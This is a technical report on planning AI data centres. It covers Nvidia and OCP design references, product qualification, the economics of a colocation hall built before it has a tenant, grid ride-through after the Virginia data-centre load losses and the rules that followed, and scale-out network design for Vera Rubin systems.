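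The design calls for a coolant flow of at least 1.5 litres per minute per kilowatt, which matches a 10 °C temperature rise with PG25. For 100 MW, that is 2.5 cubic metres per second.

Nvidia drew the overview from version 2.0 of its facilities design guide, dated 19 August 2026. The 250 MW example site doesn't evaporate water for cooling. It has large batteries on its 34,500-volt circuit and uses uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) only for core systems. Colocation sites, by contrast, usually protect every rack with a UPS, and operators often promise this in the lease.

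Nvidia calls the reference designs "generation-specific". They give a builder values that Nvidia has checked for one family of racks, but those values can become obsolete when the next family arrives. Much of the supporting guidance requires a login to NVOnline, Nvidia's partner portal, which a builder has to request from an Nvidia representative.

Equipment makers turn the blueprints into designs that a builder can order. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA and Partners Define a Repeatable Blueprint for AI Factory Data Centers* describes cooling blocks from nVent that can scale from tens to hundreds of megawatts, and hall designs from Schneider Electric for the GB300 NVL72, which is already the previous hardware generation.

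Siemens has a newer design for Vera Rubin, developed with Nvidia, nVent and the battery company Fluence. In its example, 32 "scalable units" form eight "deployment units" with a total computing load of about 103 MW. A scalable unit is therefore about 3.2 MW, enough for 14 Vera Rubin racks at their full 227 kW, and a deployment unit is nearly 13 MW. Siemens lists overbuilding among the risks of such large steps. A provider with a 15 MW tenant would have to build two deployment units and find another customer for almost 11 MW, or split a deployment unit and lose some of the benefit of repeating a standard design.

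### DSX Ready and what it qualifies

DSX Ready applies to individual products. Nvidia uses it to set technical requirements for battery storage and liquid cooling equipment, according to *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026). The suppliers involved include Hitachi Energy, Tesla, LG, Vertiv and LiquidStack.

Manufacturers do the testing. Under Nvidia's *BESS Qualification Overview*, a supplier of battery energy storage systems (BESS) first answers each requirement with compliant, non-compliant or exception. For every shortfall, the supplier describes what the product does now, any workaround, the risk and its plans to fix the problem. It then runs the tests and sends the data to Nvidia for approval. A buyer should ask the supplier for these answers, since an exception that Nvidia accepts could still matter at a particular site.

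Nvidia's *BESS Self-Qualification Guidelines* (2026) draw the boundary at the terminals where the battery system delivers AC. Nvidia wants evidence that the power converter responds correctly when the load jumps or the grid voltage drops, because it found no existing standard for that behaviour. The boundary leaves a good deal to the builder:

- The qualification doesn't cover transformers, switchgear, generators or the site's control system.
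- It doesn't determine how large the battery should be. Nvidia considers size irrelevant to the tests, which a reasonably sized system with good controls should pass.
- Fire safety and earthquake protection remain with local authorities and existing codes.

Nvidia also warns that passing "does not imply site-level stability". A qualified battery can save the provider from testing the converter's basic behaviour, but engineers still have to model the battery together with the rest of the site.

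Nvidia has a similar set of tests for CDUs, and a catalogue that changes as products qualify. The catalogue separates "MP-Ready" products, which are presumably ready for mass production, from "Sample-Ready" ones. A provider with a fixed opening date should check which label a model has before adding it to its drawings.

DSX Ready is easy to confuse with DGX-Ready, an older Nvidia programme that certifies colocation sites. In *What makes a data center DGX-Ready?*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Smolaks (2025) counted 38 certified colocation companies, ten of which also had a designation for liquid cooling. The certificate confirms that a site meets the technical needs of Nvidia's servers. It doesn't cover the site's resilience, commissioning or suitability for other companies' equipment, and it relies on the provider's own information. A DGX-Ready site may therefore be unable to cool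 a Vera Rubin rack, and buying DSX Ready pumps and batteries doesn't certify the site.

### Which design to follow

The choice depends mostly on what the provider knows about its tenant.

| Situation | Best starting point | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No tenant yet | ODCS v0.7 | The draft changes, or the tenant has different requirements |
| Tenant has ordered Vera Rubin racks | DSX reference design for Vera Rubin | The hall suits one generation |
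| Hyperscaler rents the whole hall | The tenant's own specification, checked against the ODCS | The next tenant can't use the hall without a refit |
| Tenant brings ordinary OCP racks | OCP's colocation guidelines | The tenant later asks for much denser racks |

The guidelines in the last row come from the Open Compute Project, which wrote them for colocation providers that host its racks. They cover the route into the building, the computer room, cooling, electrical systems and cabling. Anyone may copy them under a Creative Commons licence.

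A provider can combine these documents, but some of their requirements may conflict. The clearest example is coolant flow. Google's Deschutes CDU delivers 0.95 litres a minute per kilowatt at its stated capacity. A hall with just enough Deschutes units to meet its cooling load at that capacity would fall more than a third short of Nvidia's minimum of 1.5, although Google and Nvidia both published the ODCS.

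Backup power could cause a dispute between landlord and tenant. A provider that follows Nvidia's example and leaves most racks without a UPS saves equipment and floor space, but a bank or public agency that later rents the hall may refuse to go without one. Adding a UPS afterwards requires an electrical room that the building may not have, so a provider without a tenant should at least reserve the space.

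Where DSX and ODCS conflict, a provider with a signed Nvidia tenant should generally follow the DSX values, because the tenant's hardware has to work on opening day. The provider can still use ODCS dimensions for parts that will outlast the lease, such as doors, floors and main pipe routes, as long as they also satisfy the DSX design.

### A hall without a tenant

Suppose a colocation provider wants to build a hall with 20 MW of computing load before it has found a tenant. The building and its plant cost $12 million per megawatt, or $240 million in total, excluding computers. The $12 million includes $4 million for electrical equipment and $2 million for cooling. At a rent of $150 per kilowatt per month, a full hall earns $36 million a year. These figures are rough and illustrative, and local prices vary widely.

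The provider has to decide at the start on the structure, total power supply, main pipes and land for outdoor equipment. A common specification is most useful for these decisions because it gives the architect and contractors one set of dimensions to price. Where the ODCS doesn't set a value, the provider needs a range that covers the racks it could plausibly host.

Rack density is the largest uncertainty. If the provider assumes 250 kW everywhere and builds only 80 rack positions, a tenant with 120 kW Blackwell racks can use just 9.6 MW. The provider would still have paid the full cost of building the other 10.4 MW, and would lose almost $19 million a year in rent on it. Building room for 167 positions avoids this loss and takes about 260 square metres more floor, which adds $1.3 million at $5,000 per square metre.

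The hall therefore needs enough floor area for the least dense racks it might receive, and enough floor strength and pipe capacity for the densest. The provider can put capped connections along the main pipes, leave space overhead for cable routes, and add the branches when the tenant has chosen its racks. It shouldn't install a 250 kW supply at all 167 positions, since the branches would then total 42 MW in a 20 MW hall.

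The main coolant pipes are worth oversizing because replacing them later would mean closing the hall. At Nvidia's minimum flow, 20 MW needs 30,000 litres of coolant a minute. A single pipe carrying that at 2.5 metres per second would need an internal diameter of about 50 cm. A design that lets the coolant warm by 15 °C needs only 20,000 litres a minute and a 41 cm pipe. The wider pipe carries 50% more coolant and costs perhaps $1 million more, including valves and fittings. A real hall would probably split the flow among several pipes, but the proportions would be the same.

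Chillers are a harder decision. A Vera Rubin tenant may not need them, whereas a tenant whose racks require coolant at 30 °C would need them in warm weather. Suppose that chillers cost $10 million now. Reserving space, pipe connections and electrical capacity costs $1 million, and adding the chillers later costs $11 million. If *p* is the probability that the tenant needs them, waiting is cheaper on average when:

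1 + 11*p* < 10

That holds as long as *p* is below 82%. But if the tenant can't move in until the chillers arrive six months later, the provider also loses $18 million in rent. The condition becomes 1 + 29*p* < 10, and waiting pays only if *p* is below 31%. The chillers' delivery time therefore affects the decision more than their price does. A tenant that arrives in autumn might be able to start with dry coolers alone, which would reduce the loss.

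Leaving about 100 square metres at the row ends for future 800 VDC converters would cost $0.5 million. Without that space, a later tenant with 800-volt racks would have to give up rack positions for power cabinets.

Extra generating or cooling capacity is much more expensive than empty space. If the provider installs capacity for 25 MW in the hope of a larger tenant, the electrical and cooling equipment for the additional 5 MW costs $30 million. At 8%, the interest alone is $2.4 million a year while that equipment stands idle.

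| Precaution | Extra cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for 167 racks instead of 80 | $1.3 million | A tenant with 120 kW racks |
| Wider coolant pipes | $1 million | A tenant that needs Nvidia's minimum flow |
| Space and connections for chillers | $1 million | A tenant that needs cooler liquid |
| Space for 800 VDC converters | $0.5 million | Racks that accept only 800 volts |
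| Another 5 MW of plant | $30 million | A tenant that needs more than 20 MW |

The four smaller precautions add $3.8 million, or 1.6% of the cost of the hall. The additional plant would add 12.5%. A provider that can obtain a larger grid connection may prefer to reserve land for another block and order the equipment for it when a customer signs.

The provider can in any case wait until then to buy several items, including the CDUs, the coolant, the branches to each rack and the power equipment in the rows. But waiting risks delay, because a manufacturer may quote a lead time of a year for a transformer or a large CDU. Some providers will order common models early and accept that they may have to resell a few. A shared specification could save the most money here, since a CDU that fits many halls is easier to resell than one made for a single customer.

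The lease should then record the finished hall's supply temperature, its maximum rack weight, and the power and coolant flow available at each position, along with the version of the ODCS that the builder used. It should also state who pays for changes when the tenant replaces its racks, because a five-year-old hall may have plenty of power for the next generation but still need new branches at every position.

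## Staying connected when the grid is disturbed

Before a large site can open, its owner needs an agreement to connect to the grid. Grid operators used to ask mainly how much power a data centre would use. After several sudden losses of demand, they also ask how it will respond to disturbances on the grid. Engineers use the term "ride-through" for the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

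### How a voltage dip takes a data centre off the grid

Most disturbances begin with a short circuit on a power line, called a fault. A fallen branch or a broken conductor gives the current an easy path to earth or to another wire, and the voltage drops sharply across the surrounding area. Relays detect the fault and open the line's circuit breakers, usually within two or three cycles of the alternating current (33 to 50 milliseconds at 60 hertz), and the voltage then recovers.

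By that time, the data centre's UPSs have already switched to their own stored energy. They have to act quickly because the ITIC curve, a common guide to what computer equipment should withstand, allows a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds. What happens next depends on the equipment and its settings. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three common patterns.

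- A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers.
- A diesel rotary UPS runs the load from a flywheel while an engine starts. Staff typically have to transfer the load back by hand.
- Some sites count voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the controls move the load to backup power and keep it there until someone reconnects it.

A single fault can easily produce three voltage dips. Many faults disappear by themselves, so breakers automatically reconnect the line after a short wait. If the fault is still there, each attempt to reconnect makes the voltage dip again.

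When many data centres disconnect at once, power stations are still generating electricity for them. With less load to slow them, the generators speed up and the frequency rises above 60 Hz. The voltage also rises, because the lines carry less power and the capacitor banks that support the voltage under heavy load now push it too high. High voltage can trigger the protection at other data centres. Grid operators have to reduce generation and disconnect the capacitors within minutes.

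Data centres can disturb the grid a second time when they reconnect. The Uptime Institute notes that they recharge their batteries at that point, so demand can climb sharply. NERC therefore advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast their load may return.

### The Virginia losses of 2024 and 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's best-known cluster of data centres. Dominion Energy owns the local lines, and PJM operates the wider grid, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.

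On 10 July 2024, at about 7 pm, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line. The breakers at each end tried to reconnect the line three times, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and left 25% to 40% of the normal voltage. About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, dropped off the grid. NERC found that 1,260 MW of this disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. It attributed most of the loss to the combination of automatic reclosing and the sites' dip counters.

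Data centres in the same area dropped about 1,500 MW of load again on 17 February 2025. A much larger loss followed at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that PJM and Dominion traced it to a conductor that had pulled out of its metal sleeve. The sleeve had apparently overheated because someone had tightened the bolts on a joint incorrectly. The data centres dropped off the grid even though the breakers cleared each fault in two or three cycles, as designed.

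Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of load 24 seconds after the line failed, and another of 1,099 MW about a minute later. Together these exceed PJM's total of roughly 3,800 MW, possibly because some load had returned in between. PJM's total was almost 4% of demand on its whole grid and over a fifth of demand in Dominion's area.

PJM attributes the second loss to high voltage caused by the first. The reclosing attempts may also have contributed. The line had four faults in the 24 seconds before the first loss, enough to trigger a three-dip counter, and two more shortly before the second. PJM and Dominion's preliminary findings identified voltage ride-through only as the likely cause.

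| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | Lightning arrester | Conductor and sleeve |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Grid recovery | Frequency normal in about 4 minutes | PJM's balance within limits in 9 minutes |
| Return of the load | Hours for 1,260 MW | Within 30 minutes |

Neither event caused a blackout. Ting's network of 1.4 million sensors detected the 2026 disturbance across the entire Eastern Interconnection, the linked grids of eastern North America. Ting found that the sharpest effects lasted about two minutes. But the loss in 2026 was two and a half times as large as in 2024, and more data centres are under construction in the same area.

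### What the Grid Resilience Specification asks for

Four companies published the Grid Resilience Specification less than three months after the 2026 event. According to Mitchell, a large AI site should stay connected, return to near-full load in less than two seconds, and respond automatically.

The two-second limit rules out the usual way of running a diesel rotary UPS, because an operator can't manually reconnect a site from a control panel that quickly. It also rules out a dip counter that locks the site onto backup power. A battery UPS can probably comply if its owner changes the settings.

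Nvidia's public summary gives no voltage or frequency limits, so engineers have to take those from the specification. They also need to check what share of the original load counts as "near-full", and whether the two seconds start when the voltage drops or when it recovers. The number of dips matters just as much, because a site that stays connected through one dip but disconnects at the third would still have dropped off the grid in 2024.

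### How much storage two seconds takes

Suppose that a 1 GW site has to run entirely on stored energy for two seconds:

1,000 MW × 2 s = 2,000 MJ, or 2 GJ

2,000 MJ ÷ 3.6 MJ per kWh = 556 kWh

About seven electric car batteries hold that much energy. If the site returns to the grid steadily over the two seconds instead of all at once, it needs only half as much.

Those seven cars could not supply enough power, however. If each battery can deliver 300 kW, together they supply about 2 MW, and the site needs 1,000 MW. Ordinary battery cells storing 556 kWh cannot come close to discharging it in two seconds, so the owner has to buy many more cells to get enough power. A UPS battery that can carry 1 GW for five minutes stores 83,000 kWh, 150 times the energy the site needs for those two seconds.

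The electronics between the battery and the load also have to handle the full gigawatt. These converters cost $60 million at an assumed $60 per kilowatt, while 556 kWh of cells cost $56,000 at an assumed $100 per kilowatt-hour. During a dip to 30% of normal voltage, with current no higher than normal, the grid can deliver at most 300 MW, so storage has to provide the other 700 MW.

Running on storage for two seconds at each of the six dips of 2024 would have used 3,300 kWh, only 4% of the five-minute battery's capacity, even without recharging between dips. Sites with batteries of that size therefore have enough energy to stay in service after the third dip. Their owners set the counters to protect the computers from a grid that looks unreliable.

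### Why control is difficult

A converter has a few milliseconds to detect the dip and take over the load. Before returning the load to the grid, it has to match the timing of the grid's voltage, which may have shifted when the line opened. A gigawatt site may have 200 to 500 central UPSs of 2 to 5 MW each (NERC's range), or around 300,000 small ones in the racks. If they all wait the same time before returning the load, demand on the grid jumps. If their settings differ, some may disconnect from the grid while others stay connected.

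The storage also must not make the fault worse. Dominion found that one data centre fed current back into the fault three times during the 2026 event. This can make the relays operate incorrectly and endanger crews who assume the line is dead.

According to POWER Magazine, server hardware limits its power use to protect itself when the voltage falls and the current rises. The batteries then need to absorb power so that the site's demand on the grid stays steady. Nvidia's battery qualification programme tests some of this behaviour.

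EPRI Journal (2026) explains that a site's own transformers and cables can also expose equipment to a deeper voltage dip than the grid operator measures at the edge of the site. It adds that standards such as the ITIC curve test whether equipment survives, while ride-through rules protect the grid, and engineers have no consistent way to convert one into the other. The 2024 dips were too deep and too long for the ITIC curve, so a server that met the standard could still have failed without a UPS, even though the grid's own protection had worked normally.

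Researchers are trying to use equipment that sites already have. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) proposes control rules that adjust the output of on-site devices to keep internal voltages within safe limits. *From Liability to Asset* (2025) gives a central UPS three modes: steady supply of the load, resilience during faults, and optional support for the grid's frequency. It tests mainly the fault mode, in a simulation too simplified to show how hundreds of real units would interact.

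Hardware tests have started at a smaller scale. North American Clean Energy's *ON.energy Demonstrates Zero-Voltage Ride-Through for AI Data Centers in Independent Testing* gives the supplier's account of trials at a US national laboratory. A 7 MW unit simulated the grid, and a 20 MW unit simulated a computing load with AI power swings. ON.energy's system met all the voltage requirements that Texas was then proposing. The fluctuating load made the test more realistic than a steady one would have, but the grid simulator had less than a hundredth of the power of a gigawatt site.

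### Load swings from synchronised training

AI training can disturb the grid even when nothing has failed. Thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. It also drops when the job saves its progress or crashes. In an ordinary data centre, the power use of thousands of unrelated tasks averages out.

If a 1 GW site's demand alternates between 1,000 and 600 MW every second, the load on the grid swings by 400 MW. Large grids also oscillate naturally, as groups of distant generators swing against each other over periods of roughly one to ten seconds. A training job whose power demand varies at a similar frequency can amplify those oscillations. The job's frequency depends on the model and the software, which may change from week to week.

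A battery can smooth the swing by supplying 200 MW for one second and absorbing 200 MW for the next. Each discharge takes only 56 kWh, but the 43,200 discharges in a day total 2,400 MWh, equivalent to emptying a 100 MWh battery 24 times. Ride-through uses a battery only a few times a year, so one bought just for that could wear out quickly if the operator also used it for smoothing. Capacitors tolerate frequent cycling better than batteries and suit the fastest swings.

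Software can reduce the swings at their source. Operators can limit how fast GPUs raise or lower their power, stagger parts of the job, or give idle GPUs dummy calculations, which waste electricity. None of these methods keeps a site connected during a fault, so a builder has to give the utility separate studies for faults and for normal operation.

### Which rules bind a site

The Grid Resilience Specification is voluntary, but a grid operator's rules are binding, and the operator can refuse to connect a site that breaks them. Where the two differ, a site must follow the operator's rules. It can still meet stricter requirements in the specification if the operator allows it.

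Texas acted first. Latitude Media reports that the state's rules set minimum times that new data centres and cryptocurrency miners must stay connected during disturbances. The rules took effect on 1 August 2026. Existing sites and projects far along in the connection process are exempt, but an existing site that fails to ride through certain disturbances must report the cause and correct it within 180 days.

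The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC on 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, reported in October that the proposals were going to NERC's board. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

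NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and the data that grid planners need for their models, but they do not set a minimum for ride-through. Under the July draft, data centre operators would have to supply the settings that govern when a site trips, how it rides through a dip and how it recovers (Uptime Institute, 2026). They would also have to break down their computing equipment by type, though a colocation provider may not know this mix until its tenants move in. Planners could then predict a loss like the one in Virginia, but the standards alone would not prevent it.

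Minimum requirements should follow in 2027. A draft NERC white paper from July proposes minimums for voltage ride-through and power recovery after a fault, and lets regions set stricter ones. As of August, NERC's draft rules covered sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more. A site reaches 50 MW with about 220 Vera Rubin racks at full power.

| Document | Force | Sets minimum ride-through? | Status in early December 2026 |
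|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Resilience Specification | Voluntary | Yes | Published in October |
| Texas rules | Binding on new large loads | Yes | In effect since 1 August |
| NERC's first standards | Binding once FERC approves them | No | Submitted in November |
| NERC's later standards | Binding once FERC approves them | Yes | Expected in 2027 |
| PJM's proposal | Binding once FERC approves it | PJM was considering this in August | Submitted in November |

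The two-second return could conflict with a grid operator's instructions. After a dip of 50 milliseconds, a fast return keeps supply and demand in balance. But if a site has been running on diesel generators for 20 minutes, the operator has already reduced generation, and a gigawatt of demand returning in two seconds would cause a new disturbance. The controls therefore need a fast return for brief dips and a slow, agreed one after a longer disconnection.

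### The case for mandatory rules

Howland (2026) reported in August, in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, that PJM was considering ride-through standards because of the Virginia event. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early". He compared them with wind and solar plants, whose electronics once had similarly sensitive settings. PJM approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019, and FERC ordered mandatory national standards in 2023.

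Critics of a voluntary approach argue that owners have an incentive to disconnect from the grid early, because doing so protects their expensive computers while the whole region bears the risk. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, Owens (2026) argues that policy has to cover how data centres operate as well as who pays for the grid. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia (2026) treats the 2024 investigation as a warning that explains why mandatory rules are now coming quickly.

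Cooper (2026) argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that firm rules need not slow construction, because the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to start operating. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells ride-through equipment and would gain from such rules. The Texas sites do show that developers can finance and build to a binding standard, but they have not yet been through a major fault.

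The industry accepts much of the aim. In *3 principles to make AI data centers good grid citizens*, Baglino, Vlad Troy (Nvidia's vice president of AI infrastructure) and colleagues (2026) write that data centres should not harm the grid, should offer flexibility when it is under stress, and should help bring new supply into service. They argue that a site designed this way can make electricity more reliable and affordable.

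Companies can also agree on a specification sooner than regulators can write a rule. The Uptime Institute expects new grid rules to take two to three years or more to draft, and about as long to put into practice. A developer who orders converters in early 2027 needs a target before NERC has set its minimum. If four large companies put the same requirement in their orders, they can change what manufacturers sell.

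But a fault affects every data centre in an area at once, and the ones with the most sensitive settings determine how much load the grid loses. Voluntary adoption by four companies does not cover sites owned by others, so the critics are right that a region like northern Virginia needs binding rules. Those rules must also cover existing sites, which caused the 2024 and 2026 losses and which Texas largely exempts. For a site with a battery UPS, compliance may take little more than new settings and a test. NERC also recommends that utilities consider data centres when deciding how often a line should reconnect automatically, which could help before any owner changes a setting.

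### Flexible demand is a different service

In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and the startup Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to promote data centres that can use less grid power on request. *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) lists 20 members, including Anthropic, the utility National Grid and the power producer Constellation. The alliance is a relaunch of a largely inactive group founded in 2014.

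Ride-through means continuing to draw power from the grid during a disturbance that lasts milliseconds or seconds. Flexible demand means drawing less power from the grid for perhaps several hours when supplies are short, by delaying computing jobs or using batteries and local generators. The site plans this reduction, and the grid operator knows about it. In Virginia, by contrast, the load disconnected without warning when the grid had enough power.

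Reducing demand for hours also involves far more energy than riding through a brief dip. Google has agreed with utilities across the US that it can reduce its demand by 1 GW when needed. Covering that reduction with batteries for four hours would take 4 GWh, 7,200 times the 556 kWh in the ride-through example. Flexible sites therefore rely partly on moving or pausing work, which is far too slow to help with a 50-millisecond dip.

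The alliance wants faster connections and fewer grid upgrades in return for flexibility. Federal regulators created an opportunity for this in June, when they told regional grid operators to examine new ways to connect large, flexible customers. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, said that sites should get this treatment only if their reductions are "verifiable and enforceable". The same condition would strengthen the Grid Resilience Specification, because a grid operator can't plan around a commitment it can't test.

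One battery can provide both services if the operator never empties it. Reserving the 3,300 kWh needed for six dips would take up less than 0.1% of a 4 GWh battery. Without that reserve, the site could be unable to ride through a dip at the end of a long reduction, when the grid may still be short of power.

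## Networking the racks and starting service

NVLink's copper cables join the 72 GPUs inside a Vera Rubin rack. Larger jobs also need a network between racks. In its October announcements, Nvidia builds this network with Ethernet, the family of standards that also connects office computers. Engineers call the links inside a rack the *scale-up* network and the links between racks the *scale-out* network. Even after a hall has power, coolant and racks, the operator can't earn revenue from it until the scale-out network works and every machine is configured and tested.

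### Why the slowest transfer matters

When GPUs exchange results at the end of a training step, every GPU waits for the last piece of data to arrive. According to Converge Digest's *At HOTI 2025 Google Unveils Falcon, Swift and Firefly*, Google's Amin Vahdat said AI jobs need delays of only tens of microseconds and near-perfect predictability.

Suppose that 131,072 GPUs each receive one transfer per step, and that one transfer in a million arrives badly late. The share of steps with at least one late transfer is:

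1 − 0.999999^131,072 = 12%

Conventional Ethernet tends to send each stream of data along a single path, so two large streams can share one link while another is idle. Spectrum-X, Nvidia's combination of switches, network adapters and software, spreads traffic over the available paths and routes it around failures. Nvidia claims up to 95% network efficiency in deployments of more than 100,000 GPUs, and up to 1.6 times the performance of off-the-shelf Ethernet, but gives no test conditions for either figure.

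### How many GPUs two tiers can reach

Spectrum-6, the switch chip for the Vera Rubin generation, carries 102.4 terabits per second (Tb/s). Nvidia's hardware manual lists three main ways to divide that capacity: 128 ports at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), 256 at 400, or 512 at 200. Engineers call the number of ports on a switch its *radix*. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Morgan, 2026) describes a competing chip whose selling points include its radix.

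In a two-tier network, *leaf* switches connect to the GPUs and *spine* switches connect the leaves. To avoid a bottleneck, each leaf uses half its ports for GPUs and half for spines. A 512-port leaf therefore serves 256 endpoints. Each spine has one port for each leaf, so the network can have 512 leaves:

512 × 256 = 512² ÷ 2 = 131,072 endpoints

With 800 Gb/s ports, the same chip supports only 128² ÷ 2 = 8,192 endpoints. A third tier of switches raises the limit to the cube of the port count divided by four.

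| Port speed | Ports per switch | Endpoints with two tiers | Endpoints with three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s | 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 400 Gb/s | 256 | 32,768 | 4.2 million |
| 200 Gb/s | 512 | 131,072 | 33.6 million |

Lowering the port speed from 200 Gb/s to 100 Gb/s would add few or no ports, because the chip has only 512 main lanes. The manual lists almost the same number of ports at both speeds.

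### Splitting traffic over planes

A Rubin GPU has 1,600 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth, so a single 200 Gb/s link would leave most of it unused. A *multiplane* network gives each GPU several slower links and connects each link to a separate network, or plane. Eight planes at 200 Gb/s provide the full 1,600 Gb/s. Every GPU connects to every plane, so adding planes increases bandwidth but not the number of GPUs the network can connect. That number rises because each switch can have more ports when the links are slower.

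This explains the claim, reported by Mitchell, that up to eight planes can support more than 100,000 GPUs with fewer tiers of switches. The alternative for 131,072 GPUs is two parallel three-tier networks at 800 Gb/s.

| For 131,072 GPUs at 1,600 Gb/s each | Three tiers at 800 Gb/s | Two tiers, eight planes at 200 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 10,240 | 6,144 |
| Most switches on one path | 5 | 3 |
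| GPU bandwidth lost when one of its links fails | One half | One eighth |

The three-tier design needs 1.67 times as many switches as the multiplane design, which accounts for Nvidia's claim that multiplane networks reduce the number of switches by a factor of 1.7. The saving applies only to large sites. Up to 113 Vera Rubin racks, which draw about 26 MW at full power, fit within the 8,192-endpoint limit and can use two tiers at 800 Gb/s anyway.

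Splitting the traffic makes the adapters' job harder, because they have to divide each message among the planes and reassemble data that arrives out of order. Nvidia's slides from the Hot Chips conference list up to eight Ethernet ports and support for out-of-order delivery on the ConnectX-8, the predecessor of the ConnectX-9 adapter used in Vera Rubin systems.

The cabling also becomes more complicated. The eight-plane network has about 2.1 million links at 200 Gb/s. If every link is optical and uses one fibre in each direction, installers have to connect 4.2 million strands. The three-tier design would use about 6.3 million, but it keeps the strands of each 800 Gb/s link together, while the eight-plane network sends them to different switches.

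Nvidia's SN6800 switch handles some of that sorting internally. It contains four Spectrum-6 chips and 512 optical connectors, each with four 200 Gb/s links. The manual mentions internal "fibers shuffling", which suggests each connector reaches all four chips, so one cable could serve four planes.

In @Scale's *Physical Network Design at Scale* (2026), Meta describes how it uses software to choose where to place network equipment among thousands of rack positions and which of millions of fibre strands should connect it. Engineers used to make those choices by hand, often without recording their reasoning.

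### Meta's N-IceCube switch

Meta designed the N-IceCube switch for its own data centres. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) describe IceCube in *OCP Summit 2026* as a switch with 128 ports at 800 Gb/s. One variant uses Broadcom's Tomahawk6C chip, and the other, which Mitchell calls N-IceCube, uses Nvidia's Spectrum-6. Both go into IcePack, Meta's first liquid-cooled network rack.

Both variants run the Facebook Open Switching System (FBOSS), an operating system that Meta publishes as open source. A switch's operating system works out where data should go and writes the result into tables on the chip. FBOSS once used each chipmaker's own programming interface, but SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that Meta had adapted it to the Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI), an OCP standard that gives different chips the same set of commands.

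Meta had already used this approach with Nvidia hardware. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025 The Open Future of Networking Hardware for AI* (2025) describes a 51.2 Tb/s generation that included switches with Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia chips. N-IceCube extends the approach to a chip with twice that capacity.

In this design, Meta shares the operating system, OCP shares the interface (SAI), and the rack follows an OCP standard. Nvidia owns the Spectrum-6 chip and its internal design. SAI helps an operator keep its software when changing chips, but the chips may still handle congestion or failed links differently. An operator that mixes both variants has to test how each handles them.

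Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba also lead a new OCP effort, the Open Switch Platform Architecture, to standardise the hardware layer around the switch chip. They have submitted version 1.0 of the specification to OCP.

A builder who plans to use Meta's IcePack switch can't assume that it will fit the network positions in a row of MGX racks. IcePack follows Open Rack v3, whereas Nvidia designed its liquid-cooled SN6810-LD switch for MGX 1.2 racks, with a busbar connection at 48 to 60 volts and size 08 coolant couplings.

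### The USFP optical module

Optical modules convert a switch's electrical signals into light for the fibre, and back. Staff can replace a failed module without replacing the switch. Today's common format, OSFP, has eight lanes, so a module running at 200 Gb/s per lane carries 1.6 Tb/s. The 64 module slots in Nvidia's SN6600 switch together provide the full 102.4 Tb/s of its switch chip.

Nvidia and Cisco's Ultra-Dense Small Form Factor Pluggable (USFP) has 16 lanes in a module of similar size, with a goal of 400 Gb/s per lane:

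16 × 400 Gb/s = 6.4 Tb/s

This is four times the capacity of the OSFP module, as the companies claim. The increase comes from doubling both the number of lanes and the speed of each lane, so a switch with 200 Gb/s lanes, such as Spectrum-6, could use only 3.2 Tb/s per module. The companies also plan a 32-lane version.

Narcisi (2026), in *OCP 2026*, reports that Cisco expects 400 Gb/s lanes to be 1.3 times as efficient as 200 Gb/s lanes. If that means 1.3 times as much data for the same energy, a module with four times the capacity would draw about three times the power, or 77 watts instead of 25, in almost the same space. Cooling may therefore limit the format as much as the connector does.

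USFP is still a plan, although Nvidia calls it a standard in its announcement. According to Narcisi, the two companies intend to write an open specification through a project with other manufacturers. Until they publish it, a competing supplier can't build a compatible module.

Nvidia also sells an alternative to replaceable modules. Its *co-packaged optics* convert signals to light beside the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path. Nvidia claims five times the power efficiency and, on average, ten times as long between incidents. The disadvantage is that staff may have to remove a larger assembly to repair a fault that replacing a module would have fixed.

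### Google's Falcon transport

A *transport protocol* controls how fast computers send data, and detects and resends lost data. Google's Falcon does much of this in the network adapter's hardware. Lenoski and Dukkipati (2023) announced in *Google opens Falcon, a reliable low-latency hardware transport, to the ecosystem* that Google would share the protocol with other companies. Converge Digest's *OCP Summit Google opens Falcon for hardware transport* reports that Google contributed it to OCP and that it can carry RDMA, which lets one computer read or write another's memory without involving that other computer's main processor.

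Google shares the Falcon protocol, and Nvidia will decide how to implement it in its own adapters. Nvidia plans to support Falcon in ConnectX-10 and future BlueField products, so the plan does not cover Vera Rubin systems with ConnectX-9. Once these products are available, Nvidia and Google adapters should be able to communicate over the same transport. The two companies will still have to test them together under congestion and packet loss, when small timing differences can reduce performance.

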